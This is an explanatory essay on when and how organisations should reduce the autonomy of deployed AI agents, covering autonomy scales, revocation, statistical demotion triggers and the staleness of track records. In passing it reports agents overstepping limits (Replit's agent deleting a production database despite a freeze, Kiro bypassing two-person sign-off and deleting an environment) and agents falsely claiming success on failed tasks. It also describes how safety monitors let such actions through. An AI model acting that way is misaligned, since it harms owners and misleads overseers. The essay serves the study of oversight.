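# When AI agents should lose autonomy they were granted, and how human judgement of them fades without use

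## What does it mean to grant an AI agent autonomy and then take it back?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as looking up records, sending messages, editing files or moving money. An organisation that deploys one must decide which of those actions a person has to approve first. The common advice is to supervise the agent closely at first and relax supervision as evidence builds up that it works. Less attention goes to the reverse step, when an organisation may need to take back autonomy it has granted and return decisions to people who have not made them for a while.

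Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. At first the agent reads each complaint, checks the order and proposes an amount, and a member of staff approves or rejects every proposal. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends similar oversight for large refunds "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". After 2,000 proposals, of which staff corrected 30, the shop lets the agent pay refunds under £50 without approval, and staff check a small sample afterwards. Eight months later the shop changes its returns policy, but the agent keeps applying the old rules. When a complaint reveals this, the manager requires staff to approve every refund again, though the agent still reads the complaints and proposes the amounts.

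OpenAI's guide covers granting an agent autonomy but not taking it back. It does advise handing a case to a person once the agent has failed a set number of times, but this transfers only that conversation, and the agent keeps the same permissions with the next customer.

The *autonomy level* is how much an agent may do on a given kind of task before a person must approve or check its work. The shop raised this level for small refunds (a *promotion*) and later lowered it (a *demotion*). *Delegated authority* is broader. It covers the actions the agent may take on the shop's behalf, the resources it may use, such as the payment account and the order history, and the limits it must stay within, such as the £50 ceiling. The shop justified the promotion by the agent's *track record*, meaning the outcomes of its past actions on that kind of task, counting only those that someone checked.

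*Calibration* is the match between how reliable a person thinks a system is in a given situation and how reliable it is there. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, treat a similar match as part of sound delegation and note that a human who delegates to an agent needs either an accurate internal model of its performance or a readable account of it. The situation matters because an agent can be more reliable in some kinds of case than in others. A supervisor who knows that the refund agent is right 98.5 per cent of the time, but not that nearly all its errors involve gift cards, will still approve the wrong refunds.

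### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It names each of its five levels after the user's role.

| Level | The user's role | How the work divides | What control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request | Full control of the workflow |
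| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, often in parallel | Can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and acts over long stretches and asks for advice | Can pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over directly |
| 4 | Approver | The agent returns only when something blocks it or a consequential action needs sign-off | Approves, rejects, supplies credentials |
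| 5 | Observer | The agent plans and acts alone | Can read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues use an example to show that an agent's level of autonomy can vary while its abilities stay the same. The model, tools, computer and request are identical at every level. The user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At level 1, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search queries and summarises reports. At level 3, the agent drafts the plan and asks which areas of the literature to explore further. At level 5, the agent produces the whole report, including the data analysis, from the original request.

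Their main claim is therefore that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. They also distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, which depends on the agent's tools. An agent with only a calculator can run unsupervised all day, while one with many tools may have to ask before each step. Likewise, the shop in the example can either cut the ceiling from £50 to £20 or keep the ceiling and require approval.

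The separation between autonomy and capability is less clean than it sounds. Feng and colleagues propose to measure autonomy by running an agent without help, then adding human involvement round by round until the agent reaches a pass mark. The agent's level depends on how much help it needed. An agent that passes everything alone therefore counts as level 5, which seems to reflect its competence more than a design choice. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from ExxonMobil, avoids this by using one scale for what an agent can do and another for what it may do. Capability sets only the upper limit on permission. The paper compares the agent to an employee who could do a task alone but must still ask first. An organisation can therefore lower an agent's permitted autonomy without reassessing its abilities, so the shop's manager need not show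 that the refund agent has got worse.

Level numbers do not carry over from one scale to another, so a number means little without a written account of the permissions behind it. An agent that needs approval before every refund belongs near the bottom of the Feng scale, even though level 4 is called "approver", because the user at that level sees only blockers and consequential actions. On the ExxonMobil scale, an agent that carries out multi-step work with human approval is at the third of five levels.

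Autonomy scales also don't specify when an agent should move between levels. Zheng and colleagues observe that the five user roles come without a decision framework. Weber and Taneja (2026) state more directly in *The Digital Apprentice* that such taxonomies describe levels but leave the transitions between them unspecified. Their own design requires evidence and a recorded human decision for every promotion, and demotes the agent automatically when quality falls. Feng and colleagues' closest equivalent to a transition rule is their proposal for autonomy certificates, in which an outside body certifies the highest level at which an agent may run. If a change to the agent or its environment invalidates the certificate, the developer must renew it. The proposal leaves open how a run of bad decisions should affect the level.

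### Demotion, stopping, revoking and undoing

Demotion is one of several easily confused remedies for an agent that misbehaves. It applies to future actions. The agent keeps working, but a person must now approve its proposals before they take effect.

Stopping an agent is meant to end its work in progress, but Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe how this can fail. An agent's task has put a message in a queue and made a reservation with an outside provider. The controller cancels the task and receives confirmation, revokes the agent's access token, and sees that the local process has exited. All three observations are correct, but a remote worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a real transaction. In their tests, two runs that relied on cancellation alone let such a late effect through. So did a run that withdrew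 the authority centrally without also blocking it where the effect would occur. Two runs that did both rejected the effect. The tests used constructed scenarios without real providers, so they show that the gap exists but not how often it matters.

Revoking a credential invalidates one named token. Zhu and Wang point out that other credentials the agent derived from it, and work that another system has already accepted, may survive. Revocation is also blunter than demotion, because a refund agent without its payment token cannot pay even the refunds that staff have approved.

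Undoing applies to actions the agent has already taken. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines rollback as returning to an earlier checkpoint and taking compensating actions, where they exist, for whatever has already taken effect. In the shop's case, restoring the software to Monday's state does not bring back the money, so someone has to ask customers to return it. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) gives everyday examples: readers may remember a public message after its author deletes it, and restoring an old copy of a file can erase a colleague's later work. Whether an action is reversible thus depends largely on what backups and recovery procedures someone arranged beforehand.

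A manager who discovers a batch of wrong refunds may need all of these remedies. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), which examines public incidents with coding agents, treats recovery as a separate task because someone must still work out after a stop what ran, what the system saved and what reached the outside world. Demotion doesn't answer those questions, but it is the only remedy of these that also makes sense before anything has gone wrong.

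Demotion needs enforcement. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines 695 documented incidents, including one in July 2025 in which Replit's coding agent deleted a founder's production database despite an explicit freeze on changes. The paper concludes that a prohibition in a prompt is only another request for the agent to weigh and does not prevent the action. If the shop tells its agent to ask first but the payment system still accepts the agent's instructions, the agent's autonomy level has not changed. The study also found few controls of any kind between full delegation and shutdown, the range where demotion belongs.

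### A separate level for each kind of task

Several recent designs let an agent hold different levels of autonomy for different work. Weber and Taneja attach autonomy to a skill. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for collecting evidence about coding agents, grants it for a class of tasks. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *The Agentic Company OS*, store each skill's trust level in a field that the agents cannot edit.

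A track record is evidence about the tasks it came from, so a manager can learn little from two thousand small refunds for late parcels about how the agent would handle a disputed annual subscription. Tomašev and colleagues worry that an agent could build up a good overall reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Separate levels also make demotion less disruptive, so people will use it sooner. The manager can take back gift-card refunds and let the agent keep handling refunds for late parcels.

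Setting a separate level of autonomy for each kind of refund leaves less evidence about each one. If the shop divides its 2,000 checked proposals among 20 kinds of refund, each kind has 100 on average, and at an error rate of 1.5 per cent the manager should expect one or two errors in each. That is too few to tell a weak category from an unlucky one. A fault in the underlying model can also affect every category at once, so the shop needs a way to demote the agent in all of them together. The case for separate levels seems sound, though it rests more on this kind of reasoning than on trials.

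### Why grants persist

Temporary permissions tend to remain available after the episode that justified them has closed. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses its title as the term for such permissions and gives the example of a coding agent that has to carry a timeout setting from one file into another. The agent needs the second file for only one part of the job, but a fixed list of permitted files may leave it open for the whole run.

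Wang and colleagues found a broader version of the problem in 44 of their 695 incidents. They call it overextension of delegated authority, in which a grant remains available after its original conditions have changed, and nobody renews, narrows or returns it. Of the 44 incidents, 16 involved low autonomy and 28 involved high autonomy, but they draw no inference from this difference.

The way the study collected its cases limits what the number can show. It began with the 3,754 records that two public repositories, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, held on 17 June 2026. Searches by product name, tag and title produced 950 candidates after duplicates were removed. The study then excluded cases with no real agent, no actual harm, or no breakdown between the agent and the people who used or encountered it. In a sample of 280 records that were not among the candidates, 23 belonged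 in the collection, which would imply that the search missed roughly 230 incidents overall. An incident can also carry more than one of the study's 12 failure labels.

The researchers saw this failure in 44 of the collected public reports, about 6 per cent. The share of working agents that hold outdated permissions could be much higher, because an outdated permission that causes no trouble doesn't get reported.

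Two cases show access surviving a change that should have ended it. Microsoft's Copilot kept returning cached content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug, which let it bypass the usual two-person sign-off. It decided to delete and recreate an environment, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. Neither system had earned its access through a good track record, so these cases are no direct evidence about agents that an organisation promoted on merit.

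Tomašev and colleagues propose the opposite default, in which access lasts only while the agent keeps meeting set measures of trust, and a sudden drop cancels its tokens automatically. An organisation that wants a system like this must choose its *triggers*, the conditions that cause a demotion or a review. Four candidates stand out: the agent fails, its operating conditions change, it goes a long time without using the authority, or the stakes of a mistake rise. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists many ways an agent can change, from a new model to a revised prompt or an altered memory, and adds that its authority can become inappropriate even when the agent has not changed.

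The original grant relied on evidence about the agent and on people who knew how it behaved, but both the evidence and their knowledge go out of date. The shop's 2,000 checked proposals came from one model version, one returns policy and one season's customers. The staff who checked them saw the agent's mistakes every week. Eight months later, some have left and the rest have since seen only a small sample of its work. Wang and colleagues warn against treating a long uneventful period as a safeguard, because people come to rely on the system during it while old grants stay in force. The evidence and the staff's knowledge can go out of date at different speeds. A model update can make the track record obsolete overnight, while staff still clearly remember how the old version failed. Or the agent may stay the same for years and keep a good record, while the people who would take over from it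 forget what its errors look like.

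## How many failures should cost an agent its autonomy?

A single wrong refund is weak evidence that the shop's agent has got worse, because an agent that fails in 1 per cent of cases will issue one about every hundred cases even if nothing has changed. If a manager demoted the agent each time, staff would have to approve refunds that it handles well, but waiting for certainty would let a worsened agent keep paying out. Some single mistakes are serious enough to act on at once, so a demotion rule can use two kinds of trigger. A *severity trigger* fires after one sufficiently serious event. A *rate trigger* fires when failures become too frequent, even if each one is minor.

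### The published rules

*HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI systems, demotes an agent immediately if it makes a critical error, if its error rate exceeds the agreed limit in two consecutive work cycles, or if there are too few people to check its output. Any team member can trigger a demotion without formal approval. Bara describes the thresholds as informed estimates and leaves field testing to future work. In the paper's invented example, after one faulty software test slips through, the team keeps the agent at the same autonomy tier but checks 25 per cent of its tests instead of 15 per cent.

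Weber and Taneja rely on rates. They group an agent's outputs on one skill into windows of N and compute a correction rate for each window W:

ρ(W) = (outputs in W that a person had to correct) ÷ (all outputs in W)

The system demotes the skill automatically when ρ(W) exceeds a limit, ρ_demote, or when a measure of how unfamiliar the input is exceeds another limit, u_max. Promotion has more conditions:

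- C1: the correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- C2: the correction rate is at or below a fixed ceiling.
- Q1: if the organisation has a validated automatic scorer, a set proportion of the window's outputs reaches its pass mark.
- A person authorises the promotion, and the system records this.

Weber and Taneja give no values for the two demotion limits, and their pilot measured how output quality recovered after a shift in topic but did not measure demotion. If applied literally, C1 also has the odd effect of keeping a flawless agent at its current level, because an agent that needed no corrections in either window has not improved.

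*Soei* proposes a similar rate trigger for coding agents but calculates the rate from replayed tests as well as live work. If a model upgrade makes an agent worse, the agent could then lose its autonomy level before many users encounter the errors.

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that diagnose and repair faults in a large cloud network. The agents lose autonomy through triggers that work like circuit breakers. If the failure rate for one category of incident passes a threshold within a time window, the agent drops to a lower level of autonomy for that category. If failures spike across all categories, the whole system can fall back to an advisory mode, in which agents suggest repairs and people carry them out. This global breaker deals with faults in the underlying model. The system runs in production and resolves more than 90 per cent of well-understood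 faults without a person. Malik reports neither the thresholds nor how often a breaker tripped, so the deployment provides no evidence about how well the demotion rule works.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a second model, the classifier, reviews risky actions in the user's place. The agent returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If no user is present, the software ends the process, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains.

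*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) replaces the count with a trust score between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.8. Each anomaly multiplies the score by 0.7, and each normal outcome closes 1 per cent of the gap between the score and 1. Three anomalies in a row at the start lower the score to 0.56, 0.392 and then 0.274. The agent loses permission to change data after the second and is moved to a sandbox, an isolated environment without its former powers, after the third. Recovering from 0.56 to 0.8 takes 79 normal outcomes. Over a long run, the score can also trigger restrictions based on how often an agent fails. If failures are evenly spaced, the score of an agent that fails once in every 100 actions settles at about 0.60 after each failure. At one failure in every 33 actions, it settles at about 0.39, which is low enough for the agent to lose permission to change data.

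| Rule | What counts as a failure | What triggers demotion | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bara | Errors that people find when checking | One critical error, or two cycles above the limit | None in the field |
| Weber and Taneja | Corrections by a person | Correction rate or unfamiliarity above a limit | A pilot that did not cover demotion |
| *Soei* | Poor results in replayed tests or live work | A measure passes its threshold | Proposal only |
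| Malik | Failed repairs; overrides prompt a review | Failure rate in one category or overall | In production, without results for the breakers |
| Anthropic | Actions that the classifier blocks | Three in a row or twenty in a session | In wide use; tests cover the classifier, not the limits |
| Suresh and Gao | Blocked actions and completed ones labelled anomalous | Trust score below a threshold | Controlled trials of 23 settings |

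In the 23 settings that Suresh and Gao tried, the agent reached the sandbox after one to ten anomalies, and the legitimate request in each trial still went through. These results confirm that the mechanism works as designed, but they do not show how many anomalies should trigger a demotion, because Suresh and Gao did not measure the harm from demoting an agent too late or needlessly.

### What should count as a failure?

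The rules in the table count different things, so their limits are not comparable. The shop ultimately cares about harm, but harm comes late and often goes unreported. For example, a customer will complain about receiving too little but probably not about receiving too much.

Corrections arrive sooner but depend on how carefully people review the agent's work. *Minimal Oversight* (2026), a theory of delegation, argues that authority should rest on the agent's success rate before correction, because the rate after correction mixes the agent's competence with the reviewer's diligence. Staff fixed 30 of the refund agent's 2,000 proposals, so its own failure rate was 1.5 per cent, even though customers may have received almost perfect service. A low correction rate can also mean that reviewers have stopped checking, as Weber and Taneja acknowledge.

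An agent's own reports are a poor substitute for checking whether it failed. *CURA* (2026) examined agents that operate a computer through its screen. Of 71 failed runs on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, 64 ended with the agent claiming success, and none ended with it declaring failure.

Record-keeping can hide failures too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that if an organisation records only the actions that went ahead, the track record leaves out abandoned proposals. It also warns that if an error surfaces after the review period, the original action will count as a success unless someone links the error to it. The shop therefore has to wait for late complaints before it treats a month's refunds as free of errors.

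Counting blocked attempts can reveal a problem before the agent does harm, but the count is reliable only if the blocking is accurate. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions. At that rate, an agent taking only harmless actions would be blocked twenty times in about 5,000 actions, and almost never three times in a row by chance. Three consecutive blocks therefore suggest either that the agent keeps trying to do something forbidden or that the classifier is wrong about what the task involves. The classifier also let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and a count of blocks omits these.

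A strict gate can also penalise an agent for doing its job. When Suresh and Gao tested their gate with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on ordinary tasks with no attack, the share of tasks completed fell by 7.2 percentage points on one benchmark because the gate refused some legitimate calls. Under their rule, every refusal lowers the agent's trust score, including refusals of legitimate calls.

A severity trigger needs a written definition of a critical failure, or staff will argue about it after each incident. Anthropic graded the harm in Claude Code sessions from 0, a reversible change to local files, to 10, irreversible harm to a whole company. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7. Anthropic used this scale to compare sessions, but an organisation could use a similar one to set a threshold for demoting agents. The refund shop might define a critical failure as any payment to someone other than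 the buyer. The definition should include attempts that another control stopped. If the agent tries to refund £5,000 and the £50 ceiling blocks the payment, the shop loses nothing but learns as much about the agent as if the payment had gone through.

### What 100 checked actions can show

For minor failures, the limit has to separate bad luck from deterioration. A rule might demote the refund agent when a window of 100 checked refunds contains four or more failures. If the agent fails 1 per cent of the time and its failures are independent, about 2 per cent of windows will reach four by chance. If its failure rate has risen to 3 per cent, about 35 per cent of windows will. The rule would then take an average of about 2.8 windows (1 ÷ 0.35), or 280 checked refunds, to catch the worsened agent.

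Moving the limit by one failure changes both kinds of mistake a great deal:

| Failures in 100 that trigger demotion | Average wait before demoting an agent that fails 1% of the time | Average wait before demoting an agent that fails 3% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,260 checked refunds | 170 checked refunds |
| 4 | 5,400 checked refunds | 280 checked refunds |
| 5 | 29,000 checked refunds | 550 checked refunds |

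These waits are measured in checked refunds. If staff check 5 per cent of refunds, the agent will make about 5,700 before 280 have been checked, and some 170 of them will be wrong before the demotion. A shop that wants to react faster can gain more by checking a larger share of refunds than by adjusting the limit. Large deteriorations show up quickly in any case, because at a failure rate of 10 per cent, 99 per cent of windows contain at least four failures.

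Bara's requirement of two bad cycles in a row makes false demotions much rarer, but it also delays correct ones. If each cycle contains 100 checked actions and the limit is again four failures, the average wait before the 3 per cent agent is demoted rises from about 280 actions to nearly 1,100. A team that wants a second cycle as confirmation should set a lower limit for each cycle.

All these figures assume that failures are independent, but real ones often aren't. After the shop changed its returns policy, every refund made under the old rules was wrong. Clusters like this make a real fault easier to spot, but ten failures may have a single cause that someone can fix in an afternoon.

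A short run without failures is weak evidence that an agent's failure rate is low. If an agent fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent actions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is the *rule of three*: after n actions without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 100 refunds without a failure, the bound is 3 per cent, which is the rate the shop wants to rule out. Lowering the bound to 1 per cent takes 300 such refunds, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes 3,000.

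When the record contains some failures, the Wilson lower bound does a similar job. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses it for high-stakes decisions about which agent to trust. With p̂ as the observed share of successes, n as the number of cases and z = 1.96, the bound is:

(p̂ + z²/2n − z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The refund agent has made 2,000 proposals with 30 corrections, an observed success rate of 98.5 per cent with a lower bound of 97.9 per cent. In one category, it has made 100 proposals with one correction. Its observed rate there is higher, at 99 per cent, but the lower bound is only 94.6 per cent. By the lower bound, the agent has earned less trust in that category than it has overall.

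*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* accepts that some actions are too rare for an agent to earn wider autonomy from its record on them alone, even if every outcome has been clean. A shop that processes 40 gift-card refunds a year would need more than seven years to handle 300.

### Cumulative-sum tests

Fixed windows can miss a run of failures that crosses a boundary. Three failures at the end of one window and three at the start of the next would not trigger the four-failure rule, even though six failures in quick succession are worrying. A *cumulative-sum test* (CUSUM) avoids this by keeping a running score that rises with each failure, falls slightly with each success and never drops below zero. It raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. *Many Steps into One* (2026) uses such a test to retire shortcuts that an agent has learned. It traces the method to a 1954 paper by Page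 and the version for yes-or-no outcomes to Reynolds and Stoumbos in 1999.

The size of each step depends on the acceptable failure rate, p₀, and the unacceptable rate, p₁, that one wants to tell apart. A failure adds ln(p₁/p₀) to the score, and a success adds ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which is negative. For rates of 1 and 3 per cent, these are +1.10 and −0.020. If the score is rescaled so that a success subtracts one point, a failure adds about 54. If the shop sets the threshold at 180 points, the alarm goes off after four failures within 40 refunds, five within 95 or six within 150.

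With this threshold, the test demotes an agent that fails 1 per cent of the time about as rarely as the four-failure window does, but it demotes one that fails 3 per cent of the time after roughly 230 checked refunds instead of 280. The gain is modest because any method must wait for enough failures to tell the two rates apart.

The test also needs sensible tuning. With these steps, the score tends to rise only if the failure rate is above about 1.8 per cent. If an agent's failure rate rose from 1 to 1.5 per cent, it would set off the alarm mainly by chance. *Many Steps into One* notes that analyses of badly tuned tests either assume that the score climbs after the change or discuss the resulting delay only in general terms.

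*Behavioural self-monitoring for autonomous earth observation agents* (2026) describes a system close to a demotion rule built on this method. The system has a vision model describe the same image using six differently worded prompts, and treats disagreement among the answers as a sign of trouble. It keeps a separate cumulative sum for each attribute of the description and disables an attribute the first time its sum crosses a threshold. The designers set that threshold for a 5 per cent chance of any false alarm under simulated normal conditions. The system needs no human checker, but it would miss an error that the model repeats in all six answers.

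*CURA* applies a cumulative sum to signals such as effort and screen changes within a single task. It detected 42.3 per cent of failing runs, typically 31 steps before they ended, with a false-alarm rate of 6.6 per cent. Such alarms can interrupt some failing runs, but an organisation that counted only alarms would miss more than half of the failures.

### Why promotion is slow and demotion fast

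Bara requires at least three cycles of good results for an agent's first promotion, five for the next and eight for the last. With two-week cycles, an agent needs at least 32 weeks to move from the lowest tier to the highest, but one critical error demotes it immediately. Bara intends this asymmetry to counter the pressure on teams to delegate too early.

A better argument for it, in the absence of trials, is the cost of being wrong.

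A needless demotion wastes staff time, and the manager can see it happening. A needless promotion, or a late demotion, lets errors through while fewer people are looking for them. Demotion also restores full checking, so the shop soon learns whether the agent had got worse.

*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) tested, in simulation, a rule that lowers an agent's authority faster than it raises it. The rule computes a readiness score (0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk) and maps it to one of six levels of authority. If the score falls by more than 0.10 in one interval, authority drops at once to the level that fits the new score. Authority rises one level only after the score exceeds the current level's upper edge by 0.05 in three consecutive readings.

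In 100 simulated runs with a sudden deterioration, the asymmetric rule cut the agent's authority in the same interval, two intervals sooner than a symmetric rule that waited for three bad readings. The symmetric rule did better when the same deterioration was spread over 5 to 20 intervals. The asymmetric rule then almost never reacted, because hardly any single drop exceeded 0.10. It left the agent with more authority than its score supported for about 16 to 19 of the 20 intervals, compared with about 10 under the symmetric rule. The simulation involved no real agent, but any trigger that responds only to sudden drops will miss a slow decline. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger based on how low the score is, but they have not tested it.

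Promotion and demotion also need different thresholds. Suppose the shop demotes the agent after three or more failures in 100 and promotes it again after any window with two or fewer. An agent with a steady 2 per cent failure rate would lose its autonomy about once every 460 checked refunds and regain it soon afterwards, although nothing about it had changed. If demotion instead takes four failures, and promotion takes three windows in a row with at most one failure each, the same agent loses its autonomy about once every 3,100 checked refunds. Engineers call this gap between thresholds *hysteresis*. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* recommends either hysteresis or a cool-down period after each change, and adds that the record of past changes must be kept in protected storage and not be supplied by the agent.

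Under the stricter promotion rule, an agent that fails 1 per cent of the time needs about 570 approved refunds on average to recover from a false demotion. If staff check 5 per cent of payments while the agent is autonomous, it will have handled around 109,000 refunds since it last regained its autonomy. For the shop's 40 gift-card refunds a year, the same recovery would take 14 years. Fast demotion therefore adds little work for common tasks, but it is close to permanent for rare ones unless the organisation finds other evidence on which to promote the agent again.

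### Do people overreact to single errors?

Demoting agents quickly might turn a human bias into policy. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperforms the human alternative. *A-SAW* (2026), a workflow for designing software with AI agents, cites this loss of confidence as a reason to review the agents' work, since review both catches defects and protects the trust that the system has already built up.

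*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) measured how individual errors affect trust. In the study, 75 people tried to pick out pictures they had seen before, with advice from an automated aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. After each of 40 trials, they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. When participants were wrong both before and after the advice, bad advice lowered trust by 4.2 points and good advice raised it by 1.6. When they were right both times, the figures were 3.7 and 1.2. In both cases, bad advice changed trust about three times as much as good advice did.

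*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) reports a lower ratio of about 1.5 and attributes it to a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues. The figure needs some caution because Kalluri says in one place that the meta-analysis covered 69 studies and in another that it covered 142. Kalluri's simulation used 1.5 as an input, but total trust lost was still only 0.07 to 0.55 of total trust gained. Kalluri's explanation is that the mechanisms for repairing trust stayed active throughout.

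Weighing a failure more heavily than a success is not in itself an overreaction, because failures are rarer in a good system and so each one carries more information. In the cumulative-sum test for the refund agent, one failure outweighs 54 successes. The same formula gives a ratio of about 4.4 for telling a 90 per cent reliable aid from a 70 per cent reliable one, which is higher than the ratio Yang and colleagues observed. By the end of their experiment, average trust was also higher for the more reliable versions of the aid, at 57, 74 and 82 points across the three.

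Algorithm aversion is a mistake when people drop a system that is still better than its replacement. If staff would get 4 per cent of refunds wrong, demoting an agent that gets 3 per cent wrong helps only if approval catches some of the agent's errors without adding new ones. The limit should therefore depend on how well the fallback performs, but none of the rules in the table includes that comparison.

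Fixing the rule in advance limits overreaction, because one embarrassing refund counts as one failure however the manager feels that day. It also limits underreaction. Participants in Yang and colleagues' study partly forgave bad advice that did no damage. The aid lost 3.7 points when they kept their own correct answer and 5.0 when they abandoned it. A manager who did the same would overlook near misses that a written rule counts. A fixed rule gives less protection if "critical error" is vague or if, as in Bara's framework, any alarmed colleague can demote the agent alone. None of these studies compares demotion by a fixed rule with demotion by a manager's judgement, so the benefit is plausible but untested.

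## Which changes in the agent or its surroundings should void its track record?

A trigger that counts failures cannot fire until the agent has failed. The refund agent's 2,000 checked proposals stopped being good evidence on the day the shop changed its returns policy, but the manager learned this only from a later complaint. If the policy change had been a trigger, staff would have resumed approving refunds before the first wrong payment.

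A track record supports autonomy only under the *operating conditions* in which the agent earned it. These include the agent's model version, instructions, tools and memory, as well as the users, data, rules and markets around it. Changes in the agent are usually easier to notice because someone has to make them, while changes in its surroundings may leave no trace in its software. For example, *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) points out that attackers can learn where an agent's limits are and keep their requests just inside them.

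### Valid evidence that no longer applies

An old test result can be genuine and still be no guide to what an agent will do today. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, a November 2026 paper by Mehdi Shajari, builds a whole authorisation system, ACCA, on this distinction. Evidence is *valid* if it is authentic and has not expired. It is *applicable* if the current situation still meets the conditions and assumptions behind it. With X as the current state of the agent and its surroundings, ACCA counts only the evidence that passes both tests:

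E* = {e : e is valid now, and e applies to X}

A change then works its way through to the agent's authority in steps:

change in X → change in E* → change in supported claims → change in authority

A claim here is a statement such as "this model is reliable enough to trade live". The organisation's policy sets permissions, spending limits and approval requirements according to which claims are supported, within a ceiling that evidence cannot raise. If a step produces no change in the next, the process stops there. A change can also skip the middle steps, as when someone edits the policy directly.

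Suppose a firm let an agent trade because its model, M1, did well in an evaluation. If the firm replaces M1 with M2, the evaluation is still valid for M1, but it doesn't justify letting the agent trade with M2. Even if the firm keeps M1, the evaluation stops applying if it assumed that volatility would stay below some limit and a market crash pushes volatility past it.

For this to work, someone must record in advance which evidence each permission depends on and which conditions that evidence assumes. ACCA keeps these links in a graph, so it can reconsider only the permissions that a change might affect.

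ACCA gives each version of an agent's authority a number, called an *epoch*, to catch actions that the agent queued before its authority was reduced. In the paper's example, the system approves an order under epoch 41 and queues it. Before the order reaches the broker, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit without anyone editing a policy, and the epoch becomes 42. The checkpoint in front of the broker rejects the order because it carries the old number. The order can go ahead only if the system approves it again under epoch 42. In the refund shop, the same check would hold back payments that the agent had queued the evening before a demotion.

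### Tests of ACCA in trading

Shajari tested the design on an open-source trading program with a simulated broker. In the main test, the market moved from a state that the evaluation had covered to a new one, while the model, prompt, tools and credentials stayed the same. The evidence from the evaluation was still valid, but it didn't apply to the new state, so the agent lost its live trading rights and could only propose simulated trades. Its order limit also fell from $10,000 to $1,000. The agent regained its authority when the market returned to the earlier state.

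Replacing the model also reduced the agent's authority, while changing a dashboard's colour theme had no effect. When the tester submitted an order approved under an old epoch, the checkpoint refused it and the broker received nothing.

Another test applied two policies to the same loss of evidence. The cautious policy ended live trading and cut the order limit to $1,000. The more tolerant one allowed live trading with a $5,000 limit. How far an agent is demoted therefore depends on the policy as well as the lost evidence, so the organisation has to decide what an agent may do when nobody has good evidence about it.

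These results show that the software follows its own rules in one domain. One person designed the framework, built the prototype and wrote its 48 trading tests. The tests also set the market state directly, so they cannot show whether ACCA would recognise a real disruption. If nobody observes a change, the epoch and the agent's authority stay the same. A hand-written list of which changes suspend which permissions might be enough for a refund shop, but Shajari has not compared ACCA with this or any other simpler alternative.

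### When the model, tools or memory change

A model upgrade can raise average accuracy and still break cases that the old version got right. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured this for models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. With one prompt, upgrading from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7 per cent of the judgements that Llama 3 had got right, and going back lost 21.8 per cent of those that Llama 3.1 had got right. Rolling back therefore also changes the agent, and it is a poor default if the recent track record belongs to the newer version. Losses were much larger with a second prompt in nearly every model family, which is a reason to count the prompt among the operating conditions.

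*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for a way to identify the cases an upgrade had broken without rerunning them, and found no single signal that worked across all six updates and six benchmarks. The new model's confidence was the best guide on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, but comparing the two versions' probabilities worked better on harder mathematics and code.

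Providers may also change a model without announcing it. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 and failed a test for safe encoding the next day. The paper suggests that a silent change in the provider's infrastructure may have been the cause, though one pass and one failure could also be ordinary variation between runs. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends fixing the model version where possible and logging it with every decision. At each update, the operator replays recorded faults and accepts the new version only if a separate validator approves its responses.

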